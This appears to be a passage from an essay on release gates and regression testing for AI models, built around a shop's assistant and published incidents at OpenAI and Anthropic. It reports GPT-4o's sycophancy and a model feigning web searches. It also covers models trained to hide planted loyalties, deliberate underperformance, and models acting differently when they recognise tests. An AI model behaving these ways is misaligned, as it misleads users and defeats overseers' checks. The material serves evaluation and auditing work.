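A test suite becomes outdated as customers ask new things. Maiorano adds cases from real conversations, from builds that the gate stopped and from deliberate attacks, and in four weeks the suite grew from 59 questions to 133. Task success drifted down over the same period. The new questions were probably harder, but without a fixed set of questions to compare against, the team can't rule out that the assistant got worse. The shop should keep a core set of questions fixed and run both versions of the assistant on every question it adds.

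Turning an incident into a test is the best way to stop the same fault from returning, but it distorts comparisons. The baseline failed each of these questions by definition, so almost any different version will look better on them. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes an exam of 889 questions that a model had repeatedly failed. After one round of training, its correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 across four runs. On a fresh exam of 2,340 questions, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%, though later rounds raised it to 16.7%. The shop can require every candidate to pass its incident questions, but it should measure progress on a random sample of what customers ask.

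Some questions also have to stay unseen. When Hamm and Zhang chose among many prompts using only ten questions per category, the chosen prompt's gain looked 6.8 points larger than it was. Even when the model writing the prompts had never seen the questions, repeated selection made the gain look 4.6 points too large. With 40 questions per category, the error was about 1 point. Their remedy is to reveal only whether a candidate passed, but a team has to read failures to fix them. Once someone has read a failed question from the final test, the team can move it to the development set and replace it with a new one.

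A strict gate with too few questions can also reject good updates. Schröder's training loop accepted any candidate with more wins than losses on its own small test, and in practice it rejected none. One accepted candidate had 25 wins and 19 losses on that test. This was far from significant, so a gate that required significance would have rejected it, but the candidate had 99 wins and 55 losses on the much larger original exam.

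A team sometimes releases a version that failed a check, for instance because the baseline has a worse fault. It should record who approved the exception and why, which result was overridden, and when the exception ends. If these records show that people keep overriding the same check, the threshold is probably wrong. AGO keeps copies of the test set and settings behind each decision, and *RAGWarrant* keeps the evidence on rejected candidates in a record that people can add to but not rewrite.

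### The shop's decision

The shop's rules and the results for the shorter answers look like this:

| Check | Result | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Replies have fewer than 60 words | All must comply | Pass |
| General benchmark | Down 1.5 points, interval −0.2 to 3.2 | Whole interval below 2 | Inconclusive |
| Judged pass rate, corrected separately for each version | About 91%, against 90% | Whole interval for any loss below 2 | Inconclusive |
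| Required facts covered, with live search | 60%, against 90% | Review any clear loss | Review |
| Store credit stated for clearance items | The manager confirms that it is missing | No confirmed omissions | Block |

The shop blocks the candidate and keeps the baseline because no pass rate could outweigh a confirmed failure to tell customers that they won't get their money back. The corrected pass rates look reassuring, though their intervals are wide. The team also has no reason to collect the thousands of extra questions needed to settle the benchmark result, since the candidate would fail anyway.

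For the next version, the team needs to change the training answers so that every reply about a clearance item mentions store credit. It can also have the baseline model write the search queries, so that training for brevity doesn't shorten them. The team adds the question about the clearance kettle to the permanent regression suite, in several wordings, along with its full-price counterpart. The retrained model is a new candidate, so it has to go through every stage again, including the tests with requests it should refuse. Until then, customers will get answers that are correct but longer than the shop would like, so waiting does little harm.

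## What have the checks at AI companies missed?

The returns manager caught the missing store credit before any customer saw it. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more testers and data than a shop, but both have released changes that made their products worse. Their reports describe four such incidents between April 2025 and April 2026 and the checks that failed to stop them.

### The update that flattered users

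On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

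OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update. Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

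The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

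### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, faults in the software and servers that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three of these faults.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

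The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave very unlikely tokens a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic thought it had fixed the underlying problem and removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding the bug.

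Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. Its evaluations did not show the drop in quality users were reporting. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

An average can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose a misrouted request were 10 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 0.08 points, and with 16% it would fall by 1.6. The 1,000-question benchmark comparison described earlier can reliably detect only a loss of 2.4 points or more, so it would probably have missed even the worst hour. But if a customer's whole conversation went to the wrong server, every request in it would have been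 10 points less likely to get a good answer.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when they became more frequent. Afterwards it developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system. It also replaced the fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens with an exact one.

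Researchers have since automated part of the search for such bugs. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the suspect serving software alongside a trusted version and compares their intermediate results to find the component where they diverge. On 17 real bugs from two widely used open-source serving programs, the tool's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at about $30 a case. The tool shortens the repair, but somebody still has to suspect a fault and have a version they trust.

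### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Released | Intended change | What went wrong | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Reduce the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
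| 26 March | Delete old reasoning once, when a user returns after more than an hour | The software deleted it again at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Limit the length of the model's messages | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Anthropic had tested the first change and found that medium effort slightly lowered quality and made waits much shorter. It judged this a good tradeoff, but many users disagreed.

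The second change made Claude forgetful and repetitive, because the model could no longer see why it had taken its earlier steps. The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions that staff ran. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its review tool on the original code, the tool found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 and enough of the surrounding code, but not with Opus 4.6.

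The third change resembles the shop's fine-tune. Opus 4.7 was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

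Anthropic gives no sample size or confidence interval for that 3% drop, and anyone who runs many tests will find some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic removed the line at once, and it now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also gives changes that might lower quality a longer trial and a gradual rollout, and more of its staff now use the same version as customers.

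### The goblins

The fourth incident was mostly harmless, but it lasted longest. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the creatures in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and no evaluation score had dropped.

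The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problems without those words.

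OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers without it, as other narrowly trained behaviors have. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit in later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

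OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it showed the same behavior, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of the creatures. A gate that compared each model only with its predecessor could have passed every step of this growth.

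### Why the tests missed these faults

The incidents have four main causes, and some have more than one:

| Cause | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| No test measured the behaviour | GPT-4o's sycophancy, the goblins |
| The tests were too noisy or too narrow | The serving faults, Claude Code's length limit |
| The tested system differed from the one customers used | The misrouted requests, the bug in idle sessions |
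| The change was too small to trip a threshold | The goblins in GPT-5.1, the first weeks of misrouting |

Adding questions to a benchmark after every miss will fix only some of these misses. More questions reduce noise, but they can't reveal a fault that begins after an hour of idleness if every test session lasts ten minutes. To find that fault, a team has to test the live product in the ways customers use it.

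Two of the bad decisions happened mostly because the companies gave too little weight to warnings they already had. OpenAI's testers had said that something was off, and Anthropic knew that medium effort lowered quality. A rule written in advance might have helped OpenAI, for instance by requiring an investigation whenever expert testers object. Anthropic needed to find out how much quality its users would give up for speed.

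Complaints from users or staff helped expose all four faults, which suggests that companies should take such complaints seriously. But this pattern is partly a result of how incidents become public. Companies choose what to publish, and they have the most reason to explain faults that customers have already noticed. They rarely report releases their gates stopped, and they can't report faults nobody has found. The four incidents therefore show how gates fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often gates fail.

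Outsiders can do little to find out what the companies' checks have missed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes after release. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering requests is the one the provider tested. Eight keep public release notes, but only two of those flag changes relevant to safety. Providers can also change the model behind a fixed name, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat", which covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six providers' terms forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence.

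The gap matters to any team that uses a model hosted by another company. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs an open model, but Groq, which hosts the same model, does not. Replicate, another host, labels each deployed version with a hash of its contents. A team that recorded this hash when it ran its tests could later check that customers were still getting the same version.

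### Comparing two versions without a list of faults

An ordinary gate tests only for faults that somebody has thought of. One way around this is model diffing, which compares two models' behaviour directly to find what has changed. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tool that shows programmers only the lines that changed in an update, so they don't have to reread the whole program.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, give both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A language model notes the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar notes, and the language model condenses each group into one statement, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then checks each statement on 500 new prompts, counting how often the difference appears and, when it does, how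 often it goes in the stated direction.

When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found differences that Google had not documented. They confirmed two of these by counting: the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. They also tried the method on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It detected the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs, and found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

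The method failed on a Gemma model that others had trained to assume its user is a woman. It correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but it did not find the assumption. The researchers investigated and found that few of the prompts were likely to bring it out, and that none of the answers stated it.

Some word habits are too rare for a comparison of this size to detect. Suppose mentions of goblins rose by 175%, from 4 to 11 per 10,000 answers. With 1,000 prompts, we would expect about 0.4 mentions from the old version and 1.1 from the new one, a difference nobody would notice. With 100,000 prompts, the expected counts would be 40 and 110. A team can also look where a change is likely to be concentrated, for example by testing each of ChatGPT's personalities separately.

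A language model asked to find differences between two versions of a model will usually report some, even imaginary ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this with a blind test. They sort prompts by topic, and for each topic a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A second model sees that proposal and a single new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each version. They keep the proposal only if these scores separate the two versions better than chance would. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings among the proposals they keep to 5%.

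To test the method, they secretly instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, with four runs per persona. In every run, at least one surviving statement described the persona, even without the prompts written to reveal it. The result is encouraging, but an instruction to adopt a persona affects nearly every answer, so it is easier to detect than most accidental changes.

Results from real model changes are more useful for an evaluation gate. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no test of the model's attitudes showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception.

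They also tested a model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values produced 135 proposed differences, and the blind test confirmed none of them. Prompts that ask a model to continue a text about a person or subject produced 50, and the test confirmed about ten. The retrained model's answers to these prompts were slightly vaguer and less accurate. Whether the method finds a difference therefore depends on the prompts. It can also miss rare failures because it is based on typical answers. It costs about nine cents per proposed difference, so the shop could afford to run it on every candidate.

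Other methods use data from inside the model. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to each word to find kinds of text, such as a particular format or subject, that one model handles better. It found many such differences between models with close overall scores. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of models with different designs. It describes its method as a first step and says the findings need checking by other means.

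### Agents that search for changes

A fixed set of prompts can miss a change that appears only in certain situations. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to the two models being compared, and follows up on whatever looks different. It has at most ten turns, and its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models.

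Some of its findings would be useful to a product team. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of short stories Elias Thorne. When the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, it rarely reported a difference.

In tests with planted changes, the agent was better at finding what had changed than at finding what triggered the change. In one case, the researchers altered the way a model indented its Python code, but only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the new indentation but not its link to animals. An agent with access to only one of the two models noticed neither, and across these subtle changes it nearly always did worse than the agent that could compare both. A gate always has a baseline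 model, so this result favours comparing the new model against it.

The Google team's agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about women. The researchers attribute this to the test model, which fine-tuning had also changed in more obvious ways that the agent did find. That is a fair point about the experiment, but real fine-tunes also have obvious side effects, which could distract an agent from a more serious change.

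Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Their auditing agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation, and just over half the time with the best tools, which have another model generate varied prompts. The scoring was generous because only one of the agent's ten allowed guesses had to be right.

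Human auditors also struggle to detect hidden behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts a contest in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and some failed to find it after tens of hours. In another contest, auditors had to tell which of five models were deliberately underperforming and classified only one correctly.

Most accidental changes should be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their agent could reliably detect flattery through ordinary conversation, because the model flattered in nearly every answer. A similar agent might well have noticed the change in GPT-4o. But OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem too, so a clearer report would have helped only if the company had acted on it.

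### Replaying real conversations

A more direct approach is to test the candidate on what users have asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Software takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate write the next reply. A language model then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the candidate, it repeats the count on real traffic to check how well the first count predicted the second.

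The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time across all 20 categories. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

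Replay did less well against the very simple forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better estimate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better. It gave the better estimate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A gate is meant to catch these changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will have them.

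The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main problem was that the replay software did not match the live system, rather than the conversations used. Even when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, the rates differed from those in real use. The researchers estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

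Replay can also find a problem that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is modest evidence about what replay would catch in advance, because they ran the search after the release and the behaviour was fairly common.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI has another model simulate the results of those actions, using a copy of the code from that time and records of similar actions. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Without the code copy and records, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

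Another reason to test with real conversations is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Replaying conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

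The shop should also replay whole conversations, or at least include first messages. Suppose a customer asked about a clearance kettle, the baseline explained the store credit, and the customer then asked where to send the kettle. If the replay starts at the second question, the candidate can give a good answer without mentioning store credit, because the baseline already explained it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in their early experiments, but they were estimating average rates across ChatGPT rather than looking for one missing fact.

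A team with no saved conversations can start from public ones. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more, and were right 63.9% of the time. Their estimates of how often the models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. General chats contain few questions about clearance kettles, so the shop would do better to test its refund terms by replaying old customer emails, even if it has only a few hundred.
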